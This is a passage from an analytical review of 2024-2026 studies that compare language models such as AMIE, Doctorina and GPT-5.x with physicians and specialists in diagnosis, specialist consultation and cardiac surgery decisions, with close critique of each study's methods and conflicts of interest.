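Language models have improved a good deal since OpenAI released the o1 models in 2024. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight physicians in Poland with four much newer general-purpose models and with Doctorina, a medical chatbot that combines several OpenAI models with its own instructions and software. The company behind Doctorina ran the study, and several of the researchers, including its chief medical officer, work for Doctorina.

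Clinicians wrote 150 fictional primary care cases in Polish. A separate language model played the patient, opening with one or two sentences about the complaint and giving further facts only in response to questions from the doctor or model being tested. Each doctor or model then gave a most likely diagnosis, alternatives, tests and an initial treatment. The only instruction to the four general-purpose models was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient.

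The first results column below shows how often the most likely diagnosis matched the one the case writers intended. The second also counts matches with their list of reasonable alternatives. The last two show reviewers' ratings of the tests and treatment, converted to a 0-to-100 scale.

| | Exact diagnosis | Exact or reasonable | Tests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
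| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Eight physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

All four general-purpose models gave the exact diagnosis more often than the physicians, but GPT and Gemini scored lower than the physicians on the broader measure. The physicians often chose a reasonable alternative to the intended diagnosis, while GPT and Gemini were more likely either to match it exactly or to give one outside the accepted list. Reviewers rated 26 per cent of the physicians' treatment plans poor or very poor, compared with 5 per cent of Claude's and 21 per cent of Gemini's. Results vary widely even among models released within months of one another, so a finding about one model can't be assumed to apply to the others.

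The doctors, five specialists in family or internal medicine and three second-year residents, worked under difficult conditions. Each completed 30 consultations in a session of about six hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case, without reference books or the internet. They typed to simulated patients, which is normal for a chatbot but unusual for a doctor, and couldn't see, hear or examine anyone.

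The marking had problems too. Reviewers could see whether an answer came from a physician, Doctorina or another model, and they marked the four general-purpose models separately, after the others. The researchers chose their main measure of success after the study had begun. They excluded two of the four Doctorina runs because those used a different version of the software, and based the main results on whichever of the other two had fewer technical failures. The run they did not choose still beat the physicians by 23.7 percentage points on exact diagnosis.

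A company selling an AI doctor has an interest in showing that AI beats physicians, but it has less reason to favor its competitors, and Claude did slightly better than the company's own product on both tests and treatment. The study is decent evidence that newer models can lead a typed consultation well enough to reach a diagnosis, without the finished notes that o1 had in Boston. It is much weaker evidence of how much they would outperform a doctor working normally.

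### AMIE at the Boston clinic

Simulated patients answer briefly and truthfully, and they always keep their appointments. Google has tested its AMIE system, which researchers have also tried in cardiology, on real patients at a primary care practice of the same Boston hospital. The results appeared in March as a preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman helped lead both the clinic study and the one on emergency records. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the clinic study.

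AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with no additional medical training. Instructions and software guided it through five stages: opening the conversation, taking a history, checking its leading diagnoses, presenting possible diagnoses and answering final questions. Throughout, it kept a summary of the patient, a working list of diagnoses and a note of missing information. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow.

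Patients had an urgent appointment at the practice for a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE by text from a computer at home. AMIE gave them possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers withheld from patients and clinicians to compare it later with the clinicians' plans.

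A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call during each chat. The physician had instructions to stop the chat if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterward, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

The study's safety results cover 100 conversations, and its diagnostic results cover the 98 patients who also saw a clinician. Of the 114 people who began a session, 14 did not finish it properly. Most of them had technical problems or departed from the study procedure, but two wanted to discuss pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. Their records listed a different reason for the appointment, a mismatch that would be unlikely with a simulated patient following a fixed script. Of the 100 who finished, two missed the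 planned visit, one because she was outside Massachusetts, where the law required her to be for a video appointment, and the other because the symptoms had gone.

#### Safety under supervision

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for any of the four reasons. That is encouraging, but zero stops in 100 conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The count also excludes smaller interventions, three of which the preprint describes. In one, the supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third came after AMIE told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future.

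The Lancet published the study in October 2026, and accounts of that version give a higher count. According to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes one statement the chatbot invented and five conversations in which someone added clinical information. A doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had mentioned a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

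The clinic had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. None of the patients went on to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise a real patient who needed to go there immediately. Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Supervisors said older people took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

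#### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90 per cent). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and was the first for 55 (56 per cent).

A test confirmed the final diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. For the other 52, it rested on a clinician's judgement, often because the problem went away by itself. Most of those clinicians had probably received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the visit, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against. Its accuracy was still high among patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test, though somewhat lower than among the rest.

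Physicians who were not told the source also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. To disguise the source, the researchers had cut each pair of diagnostic lists to the same length and put the plans into a common format. The disguise worked less well than in the emergency experiment. The physicians made a guess about the source in 84 per cent of cases, and about 70 per cent of those guesses were right.

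The comparison favoured the clinicians, who could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues suggest that AMIE considered more possible diagnoses because it had less information, and therefore proposed less economical tests. If so, access to records might narrow the gap. The gap also affects the economic case for replacing doctors, since a cheap consultation can become expensive if it leads to several unnecessary scans.

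Of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with attending physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. AMIE matched this group of doctors and nurse practitioners, which shows that a model can do part of the work of general practice. The closest equivalent in surgery would be the questionnaire or interview before a first consultation. None of the raters compared AMIE with surgeons or other specialists.

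#### What AMIE did for the visit

In survey responses covering 44 cases, clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 75 per cent and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57 per cent. In interviews, some compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student, which is useful to a doctor but well short of replacing one. They also said they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more of it discussing them, which is augmentation in the sense used earlier.

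Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasises this side of the results. The evidence for it comes mostly from what patients and clinicians said afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Patients became more positive about AI after using AMIE, but fewer than half thought that it seemed honest and trustworthy or that it would keep their information confidential.

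The researchers concluded in the Lancet version that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", Hits Radio reports. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, noted that a doctor had supervised every chat and spoken to every patient afterwards. A second clinician then saw the patient, so the process took more medical labour than an ordinary visit.

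Models may not be limited to text for long. In August 2026, Google introduced a version of AMIE that holds live video consultations, though so far only in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Video would let a model see a rash or a patient struggling to breathe, but the model still couldn't press on an abdomen.

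### People using a chatbot on their own

AMIE's patients had a physician watching and an appointment already booked, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health have neither. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this more common situation in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain.

Each participant received written scenarios from a set of ten, one of them about gallstones, and had to imagine having the symptoms at home. They then named possible causes and chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

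When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. People without a chatbot did just as well as those with one at choosing what to do, and significantly better at naming a condition.

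Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out important details. Only 7 of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, compared with more than 90 per cent when they were given the full scenario.

Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users lacked the knowledge to choose well among them. Small differences in wording could also lead to dangerous advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

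With a live patient, no colleague has already gathered the relevant facts, so someone has to ask for them, then make sure the patient understands the answer and acts on it. In this study, people with no medical training had to do much of that work themselves when using the chatbots.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. In the clinic study, AMIE led the conversation, asked about missing information and checked its summary with the patient, and reviewing physicians rated its history-taking highly in most cases. This gives some reason to hope that a consumer chatbot that did the same would lose fewer facts than the 2024 models did.

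The second problem is harder to judge, because AMIE's patients didn't have to decide alone what to do with its suggestions. The newer models' results on the 150 Polish cases don't resolve it either, because a language model played the patient. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated users, who named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the simulated users' scores on this measure were unrelated to real people's scores. Better models may well have improved on the 2024 result, but neither the clinic study nor the Polish comparison shows that a person alone with a chatbot now makes better decisions than one with a search engine.

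## Specialist advice to other doctors: a cardiology trial and a test on electronic consultations

Specialists spend part of their week answering other doctors' questions. A family doctor who is unsure about a rash or an abnormal blood count can refer the patient or send an electronic consultation, a written question that a specialist answers from the medical record without seeing the patient. The family doctor can now also ask a language model, and is better trained to judge its suggestions than most people who use a chatbot at home.

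A model could displace specialists without performing as well as they do, because generalists who use it might refer fewer patients, as with the electrocardiogram programs that Schwamm described. The same can happen when a specialist with a model keeps a patient who would otherwise have gone to a subspecialist.

A doctor who uses a model instead of consulting a specialist has to handle the case about as well as the specialist would have, or patients will be worse off. Specialists will lose work only if doctors also stop sending them these cases. Researchers have mostly tested whether doctors write better answers with a model than without one, which is easier to measure.

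### Inherited heart disease at Stanford

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a usually inherited thickening of the heart muscle, is a leading cause of sudden cardiac death in young adults. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm, can prevent many of these deaths if the disease is found in time. About 60 per cent of Americans who have it are undiagnosed, and 27 states have no specialised centre for it, according to O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists, though specialists themselves, would normally refer a suspected case to a subspecialist in inherited heart disease. The researchers, many of them at Google, ran a randomised trial to test whether Google's AMIE system could help general cardiologists manage such cases themselves.

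In an earlier study, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, the same team (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared AMIE on its own with three general cardiologists on 204 patients from Stanford's centre for inherited heart disease. AMIE and the cardiologists worked from the same written test reports. Four subspecialists, who did not know which answers were AMIE's, compared the answers in ten areas, including the explanation of the diagnosis and the management plan. They preferred AMIE's answers in five areas and had no clear preference in the other five. But they found clinically significant errors more often in AMIE's answers than in the cardiologists'.

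The cardiologists and AMIE tended to make opposite mistakes. Of the cardiologists' significant errors, 92 per cent were omissions, such as failing to recommend screening for the patient's relatives. About 65 per cent of AMIE's significant errors were suggestions of care that may have been unnecessary. Most of these suggestions were for extra scans or heart monitoring, but about 9 per cent of its errors involved invasive tests or procedures.

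Two months later the cardiologists revised their answers after reading AMIE's. The subspecialists preferred the revised version in 63.7 per cent of cases and the original in 3.4 per cent. Some of that preference may reflect the cardiologists' second try at the cases rather than AMIE's help, because no comparison group had a second try without AMIE.

### The randomised trial

The 2026 trial avoided this problem. For each of 107 patients from the same centre, two of nine general cardiologists at Stanford wrote separate assessments, and one of them, chosen at random, could use AMIE. That cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment and ask AMIE questions in a chat window. Both cardiologists could look at the original heart scans and tracings, while AMIE had only the written reports. Nobody received the patients' genetic test results.

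The 2024 version of AMIE had extra training on medical questions and conversations. For the trial, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, without further training. The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes how they adapted it:

1. AMIE drafted an assessment after seeing four example cases with a subspecialist's answers.
2. It wrote search queries about the case and summarised what it found on the web.
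3. It criticised its own draft in the light of those results.
4. It wrote a revised assessment for the cardiologist to read.

One of three subspecialists then compared each pair of assessments, without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

| Subspecialist's judgement, 107 cases | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (22 ties) | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) |
| Preferred management plan | 49 (45.8%) | 32 (29.9%) |
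| Preferred choice of further tests | 47 (43.9%) | 33 (30.8%) |
| Clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) |
| Important content missing | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) |

The overall preference is weaker evidence than its reported P value of 0.02 suggests. O'Sullivan and colleagues calculated that value as if the two percentages came from separate sets of cases, but a win for one cardiologist was always a loss for the other. Excluding ties, the preferences split 50 to 35, and a fair coin tossed 85 times gives a split at least that uneven about 13 per cent of the time. For errors and omissions, the researchers used a test designed for paired data, and the gap in omissions in particular is hard to attribute to chance.

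AMIE seems to have helped mainly by reminding cardiologists of things they would have left out. The subspecialists saw no clear difference in the diagnoses or referral decisions. In their comments, they mentioned wrong diagnoses and mistakes about testing roughly as often with AMIE as without it.

#### Time saved and AMIE's mistakes

Cardiologists who used AMIE said it saved them time in 50.5 per cent of cases and slowed them down in 18.7 per cent. These figures are impressions, because the cardiologists knew they were using AMIE and had not done the same cases without it.

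The answers also varied greatly between cardiologists. The supplement gives percentages for each of the nine, from which we can work out the numbers. One cardiologist used AMIE on 14 cases and said it cut the time by more than half on 13 of them, about half of all the savings of this size in the trial. The same cardiologist never reported an invented statement or an omission. Another, with 10 cases, said AMIE caused delays in seven and made a clinically significant false statement in three. AMIE may have done better on the first cardiologist's cases, but the second may also have checked it more carefully.

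Across the trial, the cardiologists reported false statements of this kind in 6.5 per cent of cases. For example, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that appeared in no report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked. AMIE also had no dates for the scans, so in one case it concluded that two measurements of how well the heart was pumping contradicted each other, when the patient had been treated between them. The 6.5 per cent excludes any mistakes the cardiologists missed, though the subspecialists may have caught some of them when they marked the final assessments.

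#### Would the subspecialist lose the patient?

In the trial, general cardiologists did better with AMIE than without it. No subspecialist wrote an assessment for comparison, so the trial did not establish whether the general cardiologists using AMIE did as well as a subspecialist would have. Subspecialists still found a clinically significant error in about one in eight of the assessments written with AMIE, but it is not known how often they would find one in assessments written by other subspecialists.

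Better advice can also lead to more referrals to subspecialists. The 2024 preprint describes a 69-year-old patient whose heart scan showed mild signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The general cardiologist thought a genetic disease was unlikely and saw no need for a referral. AMIE flagged the disease as a possibility and recommended a specialist centre, and the subspecialist agreed with its assessment.

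This effect could be large, because only about 40 of every 100 Americans with the disease have been diagnosed. If models helped doctors find 20 of the other 60, subspecialists could hand a third of all diagnosed patients to general cardiologists and still have 40 to look after. The trial can't show whether this would happen, because its patients had all reached Stanford's centre already, most of them after several heart tests, so other doctors had done much of the work of finding them.

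### A hundred electronic consultations

The doctors who used AMIE were already cardiologists. The gap in expertise between a generalist and a specialist is bigger, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from generalists who had asked specialists for help. The study was posted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026 to add newer models and a randomised study of physicians.

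The researchers started with 4,356 electronic consultations that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. They chose ten cases in each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology, neurology and infectious diseases. To protect patients, they changed details that did not affect the advice. They also filled in some missing facts, which probably made the cases easier than real consultations, where the specialist can look through the rest of the record.

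In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to know whether she could continue taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with other medicines beforehand. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The paper presents GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one, so here too the better advice included referral to a specialist.

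#### Scoring benefit and harm

To mark the answers, the researchers needed to know which actions were right for each patient and how much each one mattered. They asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions and merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists or subspecialists, rated each action without seeing the others' scores, giving 12,747 ratings in total.

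The scale ran from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A score of 3 or less meant the doctor should not take it, so recommending it was an error of commission. Scores from 4 to 6 meant the case for the action was unclear. An error could do mild harm if the action scored 7 or 3, moderate harm if it scored 8 or 2, and severe harm if it scored 9 or 1. An error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

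The researchers then tested 20 recent language models, most of them general-purpose, and four clinical retrieval tools. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9 per cent of cases and the worst in 24.6 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. A plan to do nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

Every model therefore did better than doing nothing, but that is a low standard for judging whether a model could replace a specialist. These patients had a doctor who was worried enough to ask for help, and a specialist who answered. Doing nothing is a fairer comparison where the wait for a specialist is very long, though even then the family doctor would usually do something in the meantime.

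The error rates assume that the doctor follows the answer and adds nothing to it. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the family doctor. Wu and colleagues found that the language model they used to mark the answers often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it, though its marks agreed with physicians' marks about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Still, the percentages are better for ranking systems than for predicting how many patients would come to harm.

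The researchers also made ten versions of each case by adding details that specialists judged irrelevant, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model's score fell. Real records are full of such details, and part of a specialist's skill is knowing which to ignore.

#### Precision, recall and F1

The study's main score combines two questions about an answer. Precision is the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included. F1 combines them:

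F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This average stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer can't score well by listing everything or by making one safe suggestion.

Suppose a patient has a simple urinary infection and the experts want three things: a urine test, an antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Answer A recommends the test, the antibiotic and an opioid painkiller that the patient shouldn't have. Two of its three recommendations are right and it covers two of the three things needed, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 67 per cent. Answer B recommends the test and gives the advice but omits the antibiotic, which leaves the infection untreated. Its F1 is still higher, at 80 per cent, because its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 67 per cent.

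Wu and colleagues avoid this by giving mild items a weight of 1, moderate items 8 and severe items 24. For example, the antibiotic might have a weight of 24, the urine test 8 and the advice 1, while the opioid might count as a moderate error with a weight of 8.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% | 32 ÷ 33 = 97% | 88% |
| Answer B | 9 ÷ 9 = 100% | 9 ÷ 33 = 27% | 43% |

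Answer A now scores much higher. On the real cases, nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, so they were more likely to leave out something useful than to recommend something harmful. AMIE mostly made the opposite kind of error in 2024, but the subspecialists in that study counted unnecessary tests as errors. The raters in this test considered only medical harm to the patient, so a pointless but harmless scan lowered an answer's score only slightly.

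### A hundred and one generalists with GPT-5.4

The randomised part of the study bears more directly on displacement, because it gave the model to the kind of doctor who sends electronic consultations. In April 2026, 101 fully trained American physicians, nearly all of them in internal, family or emergency medicine, wrote management plans for six cases each. They did two cases with ordinary reference sources and internet searches but no AI tools, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. This crossover design compares each doctor's own results across the three conditions, so differences in skill between doctors matter less.

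Physicians scored higher on F1 when they had access to GPT-5.4 or to any tool than when they had no AI. Some never used the AI they were offered. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but the users may also have differed in other ways, such as being more thorough.

Even with AI, the physicians scored lower than frontier models working alone. Wu and colleagues read the chats and found that GPT-5.4 had often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan. The physicians sent the model an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Adding all of its recommendations to their own would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, because the physicians and the model tended to miss different things.

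The study did not record why the doctors left things out. Some of them probably ignored good advice, and a later section compares this result with other studies of doctors using models. But a doctor with a real patient may have good reasons to skip some items on a long list, such as the cost, the patient's dislike of tests or a plan to deal with them at the next visit. Answers earned no credit for such reasons, though the instructions did ask for a complete plan, so a short answer was a fault under the rules of the exercise.

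As in the cardiology trial, specialists set the standard but none took the same test. A specialist answering a routine consultation might well have left out some of the follow-up too. There is good evidence that a frontier model is better than a generalist at these cases, but much less that it is as good as the specialist who used to answer them.

The study also didn't ask the physicians whether they would still have sent the question after reading GPT-5.4's answer. A doctor might feel confident enough to proceed without a specialist, or might realize that the case was more serious than it had seemed.

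### General-purpose models against clinical retrieval tools

The four clinical retrieval tools in the study, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for the general-purpose models, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

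A month earlier, a group at NYU Langone Health in New York had published the opposite result in Nature Medicine. Eric Oermann, who directs an AI laboratory there, and his colleagues compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 medical exam questions, 500 written health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench test, and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's own version of GPT.

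The general-purpose models scored higher than the clinical tools on all three tests. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate, the two clinical tools, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0 per cent, Gemini 79.3, Claude 77.0 and the two clinical tools just above 60.

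#### Replies and interests

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. Its main scientific objection was that the exam and HealthBench questions are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the answers in training. Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the paper's peer reviewers had raised the same problem, and that the NYU group had added the 100 doctors' questions in response. Three physicians from a panel of twelve judged each answer to those questions without knowing which system had written it.

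Even that part of the study has weaknesses. OpenEvidence objected that the NYU group had not explained how it selected the questions, and the group published only a sample of them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that overall rankings by physicians would favour the more fluent and conversational models. She still considered this comparison one of the most convincing parts of the study.

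The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that UpToDate's owner said the study had "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers". The company also argued that refusing to answer a vague or risky question may be safer. That is a fair point about a tool for doctors, who can ask again with more detail, but a refusal is less helpful to a family doctor who has no specialist to turn to and needs an answer today.

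OpenEvidence also accused the NYU group of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product and published the paper after the company refused. Oermann replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require.

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. They published it within two weeks as *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Physicians in that study preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the 620 main questions, helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

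If anything, Wu and colleagues' interests lie with general-purpose models. Several of them have worked as consultants or visiting researchers for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which makes such models, but their results favoured the retrieval tools.

| Study | Main questions | Who marked the answers | Better systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann and colleagues | Exam questions, HealthBench, 100 questions to NYU's version of GPT | AI models; 12 physicians for the NYU questions | General-purpose |
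| *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* | 620 questions to OpenEvidence, 187 from HealthBench | 149 physicians | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 electronic consultations and 1,000 variants | AI model using experts' ratings | Clinical retrieval tools |

#### Why the results differ

In both studies that used questions doctors had asked AI in their everyday work, the kind of system the doctors had originally asked performed best. People learn what a tool is good at and phrase their questions to suit it. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU doctors' questions tended to be short, while those in the OpenEvidence comparison were far longer.

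How researchers access the systems may also affect the scores. The NYU group typed every question into the clinical tools by hand, because the companies didn't offer the group a direct software connection. Wu and colleagues had used both methods, and every clinical product they could compare scored lower when the questions were typed by hand. They tested the products at different times, so updates could explain some of the difference. But the scores from typing by hand may be more relevant, because doctors in a clinic use the ordinary product.

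General-purpose models did better when the researchers asked for a complete plan. The clinical tools did slightly worse, probably because their makers had already written instructions for medical answers, but they outperformed the general-purpose models with or without the request. By then the researchers had published some of the cases, but no system did suspiciously better on those than on the cases they had kept private.

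The electronic consultations are the best of the three tests for judging the kind of advice specialists give. Doctors had actually sent these questions to human specialists, and the scoring reflects how much harm an error could do. On this evidence, a generalist with a difficult case is safer using a good retrieval tool than an ordinary chatbot. That advantage could easily disappear, because general-purpose models can also search the medical literature, as AMIE did in the cardiology trial.

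Some doctors already use both OpenEvidence and general-purpose models. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who helped lead the work on electronic consultations, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general-purpose model for a second opinion on tricky cases. Giving a second opinion is closer to what a specialist does than looking up a dose is.

### Outcomes and procedures

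None of these studies followed a patient whose doctor had acted on the AI's advice. The Stanford heart patients had already received their care, and the consultation cases were altered versions of old ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues say they did not use AMIE in live care because they don't consider language models ready for it.

Oermann told Palmer that one alternative to a randomised trial would be to follow large numbers of patients whose doctors do or don't have access to language models. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, proposed comparing deaths, readmissions and malpractice claims across hospital systems that happen to have adopted different tools. Such comparisons would be quicker than a trial, but hospitals that adopt a tool early may differ from the others in many ways that also affect their patients.

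The studies also tested only advice. A general cardiologist with AMIE may correctly decide that a patient needs a defibrillator, but someone still has to implant it. A gastroenterologist answers questions about bowel disease and also passes a camera into the bowel. None of the ten specialties in the consultation study was surgical, and in every case a doctor had thought a specialist could answer in writing. In terms of the bundling argument, hospitals had already separated these tasks from the rest of the specialist's job before language models arrived.

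Surgeons also receive questions like these. With a model's help, a family doctor might manage mild gallstone pain without a referral, or order the scan of the bile ducts before referring the patient. The surgeon would then see fewer patients who turn out not to need an operation and more who do. Patients who need their gallbladder removed would still have to see a surgeon, but a surgeon who earns much of their income from consultations might lose money, depending on how insurers pay for them.

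## Deciding whether and how to operate

A surgeon has to judge whether an operation is worth its risks, which operation to do, when to do it and how to handle any complications. For a woman with breast cancer, the surgeon might remove only the tumour or the whole breast. She might have chemotherapy first to shrink the tumour. The surgeon could rebuild the breast during the same operation, months later or not at all. If she bleeds after the operation, someone has to decide whether to reopen the wound.

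Often more than one answer is acceptable. Two operations may control a disease equally well but carry different risks, and surgeons tend to do best with the methods they use most. Patients also differ in what they are willing to put up with. A test of a model can allow for these differences. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 20 senior doctors from six disciplines write 240 rules for a good plan across 40 complicated lung cancer cases. Of these rules, 101 applied only under certain conditions. Most studies instead compare the model's advice with a single reference answer, usually what the patient's own doctors did.

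### Fifteen heart surgery cases from Stanford

One of the most detailed tests of models' surgical judgement comes from Stanford University. For *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three senior heart surgeons wrote 15 cases inspired by real patients, each with an open-ended question and a reference answer. The questions covered choosing drugs and operations, interpreting blood-flow measurements and managing complications.

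Five models answered them. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reason at length before answering, while GPT-4 is an older general-purpose model. The fifth, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, has extra biomedical training. Each model wrote three separate answers to each case and then merged them into one.

Five other senior surgeons judged each merged answer on ten yes-or-no questions, without knowing which model had written it. Five questions carried the most weight: whether the answer was safe, was based on evidence, would benefit the patient, helped with the decision and avoided invented information. The researchers converted the scores, which were out of 24 points, to a scale from 0 to 1. After marking all the answers, the surgeons read the reference answers and could change their marks. The main results use the final marks.

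The median score was 0.90 for o1, 0.85 for o3-mini-high, 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for the biomedical model. Across all five, the surgeons agreed 92 per cent of the time that the model had understood the case, but considered the advice safe only 51 per cent of the time, and only 60 per cent of the time for o1, the top-scoring model.

Scores also depended on the task. The two highest-scoring cases averaged 0.91 and 0.88. In high-scoring cases, such as one about relieving pressure on the right side of the heart during bypass surgery, the cause pointed fairly directly to the treatment. The two lowest-scoring cases averaged 0.43 and 0.46. Low-scoring cases mostly concerned people born with malformed hearts, whose circulation differs from other people's.

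Some of the models' advice was unsafe. In one case, they had to use ultrasound measurements to choose the size of a ring for repairing a heart valve. Four of the five recommended 30 to 32 millimetres, but the reference answer was 36 to 38. A ring that is too small can obstruct blood flow or leave the valve leaking. In another case, a patient who had had a Fontan procedure, which sends blood from the body to the lungs without a pumping chamber, was deteriorating because too little blood was returning to the heart. The patient needed fluid, but GPT-4 recommended diuretics, which remove it, in an otherwise largely correct answer.

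#### What the surgeons changed their minds about

These were also the two cases in which the surgeons most often changed a yes to a no after reading the reference answer. Over the whole study, they changed 7.57 per cent of their marks from yes to no and 2.59 per cent from no to yes. Leon and colleagues conclude that experienced surgeons accept flawed advice much more often than they overlook good advice.

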